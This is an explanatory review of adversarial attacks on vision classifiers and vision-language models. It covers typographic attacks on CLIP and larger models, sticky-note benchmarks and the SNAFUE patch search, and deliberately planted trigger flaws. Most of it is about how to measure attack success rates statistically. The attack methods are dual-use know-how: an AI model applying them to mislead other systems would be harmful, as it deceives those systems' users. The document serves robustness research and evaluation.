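Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the internet. They found that many units in the half of CLIP that processes images respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. One unit, for example, responds to both piggy banks and the text "$$$". OpenAI, where the team worked, announced the result with a picture of a dog that CLIP classifies as a piggy bank when "$$$" appears on it. Handwritten labels on real objects, such as "iPod" on an apple, often changed CLIP's classification too. OpenAI described this as an attack that needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

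These were again single examples, so Goh and colleagues automated the attack. They overlaid the same text at the same eight positions, in the same style, on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. An attack succeeded if the top answer became the target class, unless the classifier had already given that answer without the text. They found some of the texts by examining units and others by searching through class names. Four of the attacks gave these results:

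| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The attack in the announcement, "$$$", is the weakest of the four. It fails on nearly two images in three, so the dog shown there is not a typical result. The word "trash", by contrast, often works.

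All four texts sit in the same places and cover a similar share of the image, so the area they hide can't explain the 59-percentage-point gap between "trash" and "$$$". Most of the gap must come from the words and their target classes. But the test didn't include meaningless text as a control, so it doesn't show how many images the classifier would get wrong if random letters covered 7% of the pixels.

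These rates come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features to choose among ImageNet's labels. The team also tested CLIP's "zero-shot" classification, which compares an image with written class names and needs no further training. Their article reports a 97% success rate for the most successful attacks, slightly above the rate for "trash", and this figure may come from the zero-shot tests.

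The success rates are calculated over all 1,000 images, including the 258 that the classifier got wrong before anyone added text. "$$$" flipped 364 images, which could include anywhere from none to all of those 258. It therefore flipped between 106 and 364 of the 742 images that the classifier had got right, a success rate of 14% to 49%. For "trash", the range is 94% to 100%.

These figures are also averages over all classes, with about one image per class. Measuring how often "$$$" makes CLIP label a chihuahua "piggy bank" would require running the test on many photographs of chihuahuas.

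The article's chihuahua photograph shows how one example can make an attack look more effective than it is. When the photograph had "pizza" written on it eight times, the classifier gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. But without the text, it gave "Chihuahua" only 17.5%, barely ahead of "Miniature Pinscher" at 14.3%. When the top label has such a low probability, it is probably easier to change than most.

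### Handwritten notes and newer models

More recent tests use vision-language models, which include CLIP and the larger models that answer questions about a picture. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside the object. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, indoors and outdoors.

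They made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they painted over the word in the colour of the note, leaving a blank note as the control. In the other, they wrote the word back digitally in a standard font.

The model had to choose between two answers, the object and the written word. For a clock with a note saying "taxi", the larger models read a question that offered only "clock" and "taxi". The accuracies for some of the models were:

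| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP (OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

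The handwritten word lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP model by 65 percentage points, to below the 50% expected from random guessing between two options. It lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than 3 points. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, the average drop was 26 points.

That average covers large differences between models of the same design. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten models that differ only in their training data and found accuracies from 68% to 92% on the handwritten notes. Among the larger models, those with a bigger language component usually did better, but Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%, while a LLaVA model with 34 billion scored 84.9%. So a statement such as "CLIP is vulnerable to written words" is incomplete without the version.

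The two-answer test makes it easier for the attack to succeed. In the test by Goh and colleagues, "piggy bank" had to beat 999 other labels, but here "taxi" only has to beat "clock". For a CLIP-type model, adding more labels could lower the attack's targeted success rate but not raise it, because a word that loses to the true label can't come first on a longer list. For the larger models, the question also mentions the attacker's word, which may make them more likely to give that answer.

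The 1,162 photographs contain 1,147 different combinations of object and word, so almost every combination appears in only one photograph. Most possible pairings of image and attack are untested. The result is a good estimate of how often an arbitrary unrelated word misleads the model, but not of how often a particular word works on a particular kind of object, such as "taxi" on clocks.

The digital versions help show whether tests with inserted attacks predict what happens with real objects, a question the banana photograph left open. Averaged over the CLIP-type models that did well on blank notes, the handwritten and digital words had the same outcome on about 85% of photographs, compared with about 81% for the larger models. But the digital words were stronger against CLIP-type models, lowering accuracy by an average of 36 points, compared with 26 for the handwritten words. The automated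 test of 2021 may therefore overstate how well a handwritten label would have worked, although it also used eight copies of the text, while a sticky note carries one. Accuracy also fell as notes took up more of the photograph.

### The same model under different attack sets

A model's rate depends heavily on who chose the words and how. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four models on the sticky notes and on two other collections of attacked images. SceneTAP contains text that a planning program wrote and placed so that it would fit naturally into the scene. The self-generated set contains misleading text that a vision-language model composed for the image in question. Before Lu and colleagues applied any defence, the models answered this share of the questions correctly:

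| Model | Handwritten notes (1,162 images) | SceneTAP (1,572) | Self-generated (4,662) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

GPT-4.1-mini seems almost immune to the typographic attacks on sticky notes but gets nearly half the answers wrong on the self-generated typographic attacks. One likely reason is that the people who wrote the notes picked words unrelated to the object, while the self-generated text is based on what is in the picture. The questions also differ between the two sets, so the choice of words may not explain the whole gap.

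Lu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision on a sample of 600 images, 200 from each of three collections. Average accuracy was 88.9% without the attack text and 57.1% with it. The error rate under attack was therefore about 43%, but that is not the attack's success rate, because the models' error rate was already about 11% without the attack text.

They used the same 600 images to find out why the text misleads the models. When they changed its appearance, for example by blurring it, rotating it or using another font, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 64.6%. When they changed or removed its meaning, for example by substituting random letters or a neutral word such as "object", accuracy reached 86.6%, close to the score on clean images. The 2021 test lacked this kind of control. The results suggest that covering part of the image causes little of the drop in accuracy, at least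 for these two models.

Each model's overall accuracy also depends on how many images come from each group. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy is 72.7% over all 8,558 attacked images (the sticky notes count twice, once handwritten and once digital). More than half of those images come from the self-generated set, where the model does worst. Giving the four groups equal weight would raise the figure to about 85%.

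These rates also belong to models from 2025 or earlier. The drop from OpenAI's CLIP to GPT-4o on the sticky notes shows how quickly a rate can go out of date, but the self-generated set shows that a model that resists simple attacks may still be fooled by harder ones.

Matching the text to the image also helped the attacker in another test. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) attacked sets of images without using the same text twice. Writing one word, such as "trash", on every image saves the work of matching texts to images, but they reasoned that a person or program checking the images would be more likely to notice it. Assigning texts to images using CLIP's similarity scores raised the success rate on CLIP by 21% compared with assigning them at random. The same scores also helped against InstructBLIP, a different model.

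## How often does an attack that fools one image fool the rest of the class?

An attack that uses a natural picture as a patch usually works on only a small part of the class. The best evidence comes from SNAFUE ("Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings"), an automated search for copy/paste attacks that Casper and colleagues published in 2022.

### From hand-made examples to an automated search

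SNAFUE grew out of the 2021 paper in which Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light onto pictures of bees. They first made "feature-level" patches, which show recognisable shapes and colours, whereas other optimised patches look like noise. To make them, they used an image generator, a network that turns a set of internal numbers into a picture. An optimisation program adjusted those numbers until the picture, pasted at random places onto photographs of bees, made the classifier answer "fly". These patches contained coloured circles, so the team guessed that a traffic light would work too. On one photograph, adding the traffic light changed the classifier's answer from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

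The guess was good, but the paper includes only the best 6 of 50 pictures, so we can't tell how well a traffic light works on bees in general. Those six are consistent with a class success rate anywhere from 12%, if the traffic light flipped no others, to 100%, if it flipped all 50. Casper and colleagues describe this evaluation as a proof of concept and ask for more rigorous ones.

SNAFUE replaces the person who guesses. For each pair of a source class and a target class, the program works as follows:

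1. It trains 30 synthetic feature-level patches to turn any image of the source class into the target class, wherever they are in the image, and keeps the ten strongest. A penalty during training discourages patches that look like the target class.
2. It runs these ten patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the classifier and records the activity in the last layer before the answer. This list of numbers is the picture's embedding. Pictures that the classifier processes in a similar way have similar embeddings.
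3. It takes the 300 natural pictures whose embeddings are closest to that of any synthetic patch. It skips a picture if the classifier already ranks the target class among its ten likeliest labels.
4. It pastes each of the 300 into the 50 validation images of the source class, at random places, and keeps the ten that raise the confidence in the target class the most.

The program measures closeness by cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|) for two embeddings u and v, which is 1 when the numbers in u and v have the same proportions. Some numbers in the embedding vary widely across the ten synthetic patches, so they probably have little to do with why the patches work. The program therefore multiplies each number by 1 − c, where c is its standard deviation across the ten patches divided by its mean, or by 0 if c is above 1. It also gives the more successful synthetic patches more weight.

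The natural pictures need to be embedded only once, which takes far less computation than pasting all 265,457 of them into each of 50 images and running the classifier more than 13 million times for every pair of classes.

The classifier was a ResNet18, a fairly small network, trained on ImageNet. The patches were large, covering 100 by 100 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, or 15% of its area. An attack succeeded if the classifier assigned the patched image to the target class. Casper and colleagues calculated the success rate by taking the share of patched images assigned to that class and subtracting the share assigned to it without a patch.

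They first tried SNAFUE on the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers they knew of, including three by Carter and colleagues. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine that in most cases resembled the originals. Three of the nine came from a paper by Hernandez and colleagues, who had made each attack for a single photograph and so never tested it on a class.

### Similar and unrelated classes

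For the main test, Casper and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the ResNet18 most easily confused it with. They then tried 100 pairs of unrelated classes, using ten kinds of clothing, such as an apron, as sources and ten traffic-related objects, such as a fire engine, as targets. They chose these classes because clothing usually appears on people, and a car's vision system has to recognise pedestrians.

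| | Similar classes | Unrelated classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Patches kept (ten per pair) | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Pairs in which some patch fooled at least one image | 4,999 | 87 |
| Patches that fooled at least one image | not given | 54% |
| Patches that fooled at least half the class | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs whose best patch fooled at least half the class | 963 (19.3%) | 1 (1%) |

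In about four out of five of the similar pairs, even the best of the ten patches failed on more than half of the class. The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the program chose the patches using the same 50 images it scored them on.

The unrelated pairs answer this question most directly. Of the roughly 540 patches that fooled at least one image, only one fooled half the class. That patch fooled at most 50 images, while the others fooled at least one each, or more than 500 in total. So although a strong patch fools more images than a weak one, a fooled image picked at random would come from the strong patch less than one time in ten.

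Synthetic patches usually fooled the ResNet18 on more than half of the images, even between unrelated classes, so the network is still vulnerable to patches. Either natural pictures make weak patches for unrelated classes, or SNAFUE failed to find the good ones. Casper and colleagues leave both explanations open. SNAFUE can only find pictures that are in its collection, and it may miss some of those.

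### The control

Casper and colleagues also cut patches from the middle of images of the target class. For an attack meant to get whales classified as sharks, this would be a piece of a shark photograph. They kept the same fraction of these patches after screening and report a success rate of 10.4%, compared with SNAFUE's 6.9%. They don't define the 10.4% separately, but it is presumably also the share of patches that fooled at least half the class.

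Patches cut from a picture of the target worked more often than those found by SNAFUE's more elaborate search. They are the better choice for an attacker who only wants the wrong label and doesn't mind a patch that shows the target. The comparison counts less against SNAFUE as a way to study the classifier, since labeling a piece of a shark "great white shark" is hardly a mistake. SNAFUE discarded the pictures in which the classifier most readily recognized the target, and still got two thirds as many successes.

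The control also shows that the test is demanding, because even a piece of the real target covering 15% of the image seldom fooled the classifier on half the images in a similar class. In the 2021 paper, using whole pictures of the target class as patches left the average confidence in the target at only 0.24%. Those patches were smaller (a sixteenth of the image) and had not been screened for strength, and the source images were random.

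This control doesn't show whether the embeddings helped. Testing that would require screening 300 randomly drawn natural pictures and keeping the best ten. If 5% of the 300 fooled half the class, the search would have added little.

### Why one fooled image misleads

Some images are much easier to flip than others. Define the margin of an image x as

m(x) = log [P(s | x) / P(t | x)],

where P(s | x) and P(t | x) are the classifier's probabilities for the source class and the target class. The margin is 0 on the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely. Suppose that a patch lowers the margin by the same amount d on every image, and that no third class gets in the way. The patch then flips exactly the images with m(x) < d.

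If five photographs of whales have margins of 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 5, a patch with d = 0.5 flips one of them, a patch with d = 2.5 flips three, and a patch with d = 6 flips all five. All three patches flip the first photograph, so we can't tell from that photograph alone which patch we have.

A real patch affects some images more than others, which gives an author a second way to choose, deliberately or not, an example that makes the attack look more effective than it usually is. The six bees are the images on which the traffic light had the largest effect, regardless of their margins.

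The position, size and angle of the patch may also suit that one image. The "plate" patch of Kimhi and colleagues, for example, did far better at the best position for each image than at a random one. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, optimised patches for 100 target classes, following Brown and colleagues, and tested each on 512 images. Success fell steeply once the patch's side was less than 30% of the image's. Patches optimised for a wide range of angles did better on average than more specialised ones but worse at their best angle, so a photograph taken at the best angle would favour a specialised patch.

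Position mattered much less in their tests. Placing the patch where the classifier was most sensitive worked only slightly better than random placement, and the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the results for the "plate" patch. A general rule for placing the patch may not help much across many images, even though most images have some position that works.

Readers also rarely see the failures. The 2021 paper is better than most because it gives the numbers behind its galleries. Casper and colleagues show the best 5 of 64 attacks on a classifier they had not used to make the patches, and add that many of the attacks failed. To test printed patches, they made 100, printed the 10 strongest and photographed each beside nine objects. The average confidence in the target was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so results varied widely even among the selected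 patches. They also tried to make traffic lights look like flies, but they report in a later paper that these examples did not cause the targeted mistake.

Finally, the patch may resemble the target. SNAFUE got hippopotamuses classified as Indian elephants by pasting in African elephants, which the filter in step 3 had failed to remove. A synthetic patch from the 2021 paper was meant to make the classifier answer "pufferfish" while looking like something else. On its own, the patch is clearly a crane, but it has some of a pufferfish's patterning and colour, which may stand out more when the patch is small. A reader who sees the crane in a published picture may be more surprised by the classifier's answer than they should be.

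### The choice of source images

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues measured how much images differ in their vulnerability to attack. They took the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven classifiers all labelled correctly and attacked each one with three common methods for computing image-specific changes. They computed each change on one classifier and tested it on another, for 42 combinations per image. Averaged over the three methods, many images were misclassified in 10 to 20 of the combinations, but 585 were misclassified in fewer than 5 and 1,743 in more than 25.

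When Ozbulak and colleagues replaced the attacks with random noise or contrast changes, under the same limit on the change to each pixel, 9,615 images (about half) still got a wrong label from at least one classifier. Attacks transferred between classifiers far more often on these images than on the rest. If a paper's example is one of these images, noise alone might have changed its label.

They also looked for a way to recognise such images beforehand. One measure was the ratio of the classifier's second-highest probability to its highest, which is close to 1 when there is a close runner-up. Its correlation with the number of successful combinations was between 0.42 and 0.58, depending on the attack. Images with a close runner-up also needed smaller changes. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation, so nearness to the decision boundary is an important but partial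 explanation.

In the most quoted result from Ozbulak and colleagues, the success rate differed by up to 12.5% between the luckiest and unluckiest of 10,000 random draws, each of 1,000 images, a common number in such tests. This is less alarming than it sounds, because if an attack works on half of all images, chance alone will spread 10,000 such draws over about 12 percentage points. A single draw will usually land within 3 points of the true rate. Choosing the images in a biased way is a greater danger than drawing them at random. When Ozbulak and colleagues drew only from images for which the model rated a second class almost as likely as its first choice, the attacks worked more easily and needed smaller changes.

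These results are for changes spread over the whole image and computed separately for each image. The images that are easy to fool this way may well be easy to fool with a fixed patch too, but the study didn't test patches.

Later work tries to predict how hard an image will be to attack. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) proposes a score for attacks that make an object detector miss a person. The score is calculated from the detector's response to the unaltered image and is meant to predict how much optimisation the attack will need.

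### Easy and hard classes

Attack success also varies between classes. SNAFUE's 3,451 strong patches were concentrated in 963 of the 5,000 similar pairs of classes, and the other pairs had none. If every patch had the same 6.9% chance of being strong, independently of the others, about 2,550 pairs would have at least one.

Dogs are an easy source. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) sorted the results of two of the three attack methods by the kind of object in the image. With two methods and 42 combinations, each photograph could produce up to 84 successes. The counts work out to about 21 per photograph for dogs and about 12 for birds.

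One likely reason is that ImageNet has so many breeds of dog. In the hierarchy Ozbulak and colleagues used, 130 of the 1,000 classes are dogs or close relatives, and 84.6% of the successful attacks on these images changed the label to another class in that group. Over all images, 71% of successful attacks produced a label that was already among the classifier's top five for the unaltered image. They ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. An untargeted success rate on a dog class may mostly measure confusion between breeds.

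On CIFAR-10, cats are consistently hard to protect. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) names cats and deer as the most vulnerable classes in its tests with image-specific attacks on a ResNet-18. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) reached a similar result without running attacks, by calculating for each class the average size of change that provably can't alter the label. Cats had the lowest average in 76% of the 17 models, all of which were trained to resist attacks. Images that a model already misclassifies count as 0 in this average, so cats may score low partly because they are hard to classify.

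The target class matters as well. Fendley and colleagues found a strong dependence on it among their 100 patches, so much that they reported the best, middle and worst targets separately. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives an example from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The same attack method had these targeted success rates:

| Classifier attacked | Target "bicycle" | Target "road" |
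| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 95.3% | 14.6% |
| MobileNet | 95.6% | 15.5% |
| VGG | 90.9% | 26.5% |
| ViT | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Average of all seven tested | 93.6% | 40.5% |

The paper's explanation is that classifiers recognise some classes by features such as colour, which are hard to imitate with an adversarial change. But "road" was an easy target on ViT, so how hard a class is to target depends on the classifier. A high success rate for one combination of source class, target class and model is weak evidence about any other.

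### What a single example can prove

One fooled image is enough to disprove a claim that an attack never works. If a manufacturer states that no sticker can make its classifier mistake a stop sign for another sign, a single photograph of such a mistake proves the claim false, even if the sticker works on only 1% of stop signs.

An example can also point to the cause of an error, which someone repairing the classifier may need more than a success rate. Using SNAFUE, Casper and colleagues found that pictures of cats made the ResNet18 classify envelopes as cartons, and that pictures of young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. They attribute both errors to biases in the training photographs. They think other patches worked because the network represented two unlike things, such as black-and-white birds and killer whales, in much the same way. More varied photographs of cartons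 might fix the error with the cats, but it is less clear that more photographs would help the network separate the birds from the whales.

Such a diagnosis can be correct even when the success rate is low. In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted four flaws that everyday objects would trigger. For instance, they changed the labels on training photographs so that the classifier would learn to answer "cicada" when a fork was in the picture. The cause is therefore known, yet the fork worked on only 30.8% of the validation images, and the most effective of the four objects, a donut, worked on 42.8%.

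The cause is harder to identify by looking at the patches. SNAFUE's ten patches for getting one breed of dog, the redbone, classified as another, the vizsla, contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and each of these features appeared in several patches. Casper and colleagues could not tell by looking which of them mattered. A single patch would provide even less evidence.

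In a test in the 2023 paper, participants saw images that a diagnostic method had produced for each of 12 planted flaws and had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Each of the nine methods had a separate group of 100 participants. SNAFUE and the feature-level patches were among the best methods, but participants didn't pick the right answer more than half the time with any method, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Planted flaws also tend to be unusually strong, so natural ones may be harder to identify.

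The explanation is therefore a hypothesis to test, starting with the same photograph. To check whether the coloured lights make the classifier label the bee a fly, one can paste in the traffic light with its lights blacked out, and then three coloured balls without the traffic light. If only the balls produce the fly label, the coloured lights are probably responsible, at least for this bee.

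## How many images are needed, and what does picking the best attack do to the score?

A patch that flips 25 of a class's 50 validation images has a success rate of 50% on those images. On 50 other photographs of the same class, the rate would probably be somewhat higher or lower. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a published success rate for attacks on language models estimates the probability of success over some larger population of cases. For the success rate on a class such as grey whales, that population might be all the grey whale photographs that could have ended up in the dataset.

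### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. If we treat images the same way, and one fixed attack flips a share p of n images, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is roughly how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one. For 25 flips in 50 images, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate. If many people repeated the test on fresh images, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate.

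The simple interval fails when the set is small or the rate is extreme. With no flips in 50 images the standard error is 0, so the interval shrinks to exactly 0%, as if the test had proved that the patch never works. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that simple 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For small sets they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

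[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 25 flips in 50 images, z²/n is 0.077, so the centre is (0.5 + 0.038) / 1.077 = 0.5. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.005 + 0.0004) / 1.077 = 0.134, so the interval is about 37% to 63%.

| Flips | Images | Observed rate | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
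| 2 | 50 | 4% | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 25 | 50 | 50% | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% |
| 400 | 1,000 | 40% | 37.0% to 43.0% | 37.0% to 43.1% |

The choice of formula matters a lot in the first two rows but hardly at all in the last two. A patch with a true rate of 6% has a 4.5% chance (0.94 to the 50th power) of flipping none of 50 images, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate near 6%.

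Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many images. For a success rate near 50%, a margin of 10 points takes about 100 images, 5 points about 400, and 3 points a little over 1,000.

### What 50 images per class allow

If "typical" means that an attack flips more than half of the class, 50 images can show whether an attack is typical only when its success rate is well away from 50%. The Wilson interval lies entirely above 50% if the attack flips at least 32 of the 50 images, and entirely below 50% if it flips at most 18. Counts from 19 to 31 are inconclusive. A patch with a true rate of 45% has a 29% chance of flipping 25 or more, so a list of patches that "fooled at least half the class" will usually include some whose true rate is below 50%.

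The margin grows if the experimenter counts only the images that the classifier got right before the attack. In the whale example, this left 40 images, and the interval is 29% to 58% for the targeted rate of 42.5% and 52% to 80% for the untargeted rate of 67.5%.

Comparisons between classes need particular care because chance alone can produce large differences in scores. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 50% on every one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If we tested 50 images per class, chance would put the highest class score above 70% and the lowest below 30%.

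When an experimenter compares an attack with a control patch, comparing the results image by image gives a more precise estimate from the same 50 images. Suppose the attack flips 25 images and the control flips 15 of those same 25. If we treat the two results as coming from separate sets of images, the simple 95% interval for the 20-point difference is 1 to 39 points. Subtracting the results image by image, as Miller recommends, narrows it to 9 to 31 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that simple intervals like these are too narrow for small sets, so they suggest a Bayesian version.

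Getting more images of the class is harder. ImageNet's test labels aren't public, and the classifier has already learned from the training images. New photographs avoid both problems, but someone has to collect and label them.

### The best of 300 candidates

So far we have assumed that the attack was chosen before anyone looked at the images. Suppose instead that someone tries 300 candidate patches on the same 50 images and publishes the highest score, and that every patch has the same true success rate of 20%.

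Each candidate flips 10 images on average, but some flip more by chance. If q is the chance that one candidate flips at least k images, and the candidates' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 300 does so is 1 − (1 − q)³⁰⁰.

| Flips, k | Apparent rate | Chance for one candidate, q | Chance for at least one of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 34% | 1.4% | 99% |
| 18 | 36% | 0.63% | 85% |
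| 19 | 38% | 0.25% | 53% |
| 20 | 40% | 0.09% | 24% |
| 21 | 42% | 0.03% | 9% |

Adding up the last column for every k from 1 to 50 gives an average of 18.7 flips for the best candidate, so a patch with a true rate of 20% appears to reach about 37%. Keeping the ten best candidates doesn't help much, because they still average about 33%.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for picking the best patch, because its formula assumes that nobody used the score to choose the patch. For 19 flips in 50 images, the Wilson interval is 26% to 52%, which excludes the true rate of 20%.

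Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found it in their own software, which tries dozens of prediction models on a dataset and had been reporting the best test score. They use σ√(2 ln K) as an upper limit on the average inflation, where σ is the standard error of one score and K is the number of candidates. With 300 patches and 50 images, the limit is 19 points, close to the 17 points in the exact calculation. With 1,000 images, the limit falls to about 4 points.

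Zhang and Zhao measured an inflation of at most 0.27 points in their software, about a fifth of what the formula gave. The candidates shared the same test cases, so an easy set of cases raised all their scores together without favouring any of them. This can also happen with patches, since almost any patch may flip an image close to the decision boundary. If r is the correlation between two candidates' results on the same image, the inflation shrinks to roughly √(1 − r) times its value for independent candidates. With r = 0.5, the best of the 300 patches would appear to reach about 32% instead of 37%.

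The inflation is also smaller if one candidate is much better than the others, because it is then picked for being better rather than by chance. Random placement increases the inflation by adding separate chance variation to each patch's result on each image, which makes the candidates' results less alike.

The effect also appears when the candidates are whole models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) ranked language models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winner on the other half. Over 14 benchmarks, the gap between the winner's scores on the two halves averaged 2.38 percentage points before any correction.

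### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

The remedy is to find, tune and choose the attack on one set of images, then score it once on another. In the example, the winning patch would average 20% on the second set, whatever it scored on the first. The patch's position and size are part of the choice, so an experimenter who tries four corners and keeps the best has to do that on the first set.

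If the best patch scores poorly on the second set and the experimenter tries the runner-up instead, the second set has become part of the search. Testing several patches on it is fine if the paper reports all of them. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) used half of its 4,242 records for all development and kept the other half for a single run after peer review.

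Splitting has drawbacks, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains for randomised experiments. The interval gets wider, and the smaller search set may lead to a worse choice. If an experimenter divides 50 images into two sets of 25, the margin of error for a rate near 50% grows from 13 points to 18. Cross-fitting partly solves this by choosing a patch on each half, scoring it on the other half and averaging the two scores. But the two searches may produce different patches, in which case the average describes the search method rather than any one fixed attack.

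For ImageNet, a simpler solution is to search on training images and keep all 50 validation images for the score. The classifier may respond differently to images it was trained on, so the search may not choose the best patch. That could make the attack weaker, but it wouldn't inflate its score.

### SNAFUE's scoring images

SNAFUE, the automated search for copy/paste attacks, kept ten of 300 natural pictures for each pair of classes. Casper and colleagues write that they screened the 300 on "all 50 source images from the validation set". They report average success rates over ten patches and 50 source images, and mention no other set. Since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, the paper's wording suggests that they scored the patches on the same images they used to choose them. Their released code could confirm or refute this.

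How much this inflated their main result, that 6.9% of the patches fooled at least half the class, depends on the true success rates of the 300 pictures. If the rates were all 20%, a picture would almost never reach half by luck. But if they were all 40%, each picture would have about a 10% chance of flipping 25 or more images, so about 29 of the 300 would do so. All ten patches that the program kept could then count as strong, even though none had a true rate of half the class.

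These figures assume that results are independent and that the attack is chosen by its number of flips. SNAFUE chose patches by how much they raised the classifier's confidence in the target class, which probably reduces the inflation a little. Using new random positions for the final scoring would reduce it further, but the paper doesn't say whether SNAFUE did this.

In a separate test on 100 pairs of classes, Casper and colleagues found that the ten chosen patches did better when the program screened more pictures. A larger pool may contain better patches, or it may only contain patches that scored higher by chance. Testing the chosen patches on new images would distinguish these explanations.

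Some of Casper and colleagues' results hardly depend on how they chose the patches. In nearly every pair of similar classes, some patch fooled at least one image, and this is true however they chose them. The comparison with pieces of target-class photographs is also more reliable than either rate alone, because they screened those pieces at the same ratio as the patches.

The program could fix this problem by screening the 300 pictures on 50 training images of the source class and then pasting the ten best into the 50 validation images. That would add only 500 queries to the 15,000 that the screening already takes.

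### Repeated trials on the same image

If an experimenter pastes a patch into each of 50 images at 20 random positions, that gives 1,000 results. The 20 results from one photograph aren't independent, because they show the same whale in the same light. If 400 of the results are flips, the usual interval for 400 in 1,000, which is 37% to 43%, is therefore too narrow, because it treats every result as if it came from a new image.

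The correction depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between images. If ρ is 1, each image flips from every position or from none, and the extra positions add nothing. If ρ is 0, all images are equally easy to flip and each position is as good as a new image. With m trials per image, the variance of the overall rate is larger than for independent trials by a factor of

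1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the 1,000 trials by this factor gives the number of independent images that they are worth:

| ρ | Factor | Equivalent independent images | 95% interval for 400 flips in 1,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 37% to 43% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 35% to 45% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | 31% to 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 28% to 54% |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on a set of school mathematics problems, many of which share a template. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points for ten variants of each of ten templates. With only ten templates, the ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time.

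Repeated placements still help because they give a better estimate for each image. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Trying each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and trying it four times reduces it by half, but no number of tries can reduce it by more than two thirds. In that case ρ is 1/3, so 50 images can never give a more precise estimate than 150 images tried once each, however many positions the experimenter tries. The safe procedure is to average the placements for each image first, then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages.

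Patches from one search are not independent either, because they have the same source and target classes and SNAFUE chose all ten for their similarity to the same small group of synthetic patches. If we treat SNAFUE's 50,000 patches between similar classes as independent, the 6.9% has a margin of error of only 0.2 points. The margin is between 0.4 and 0.6 points if we calculate it over the 5,000 pairs of classes, depending on how many strong patches each of the 963 successful pairs had. Calculating it over the 1,000 source classes would be safer still, because five pairs share each source class and its 50 images.

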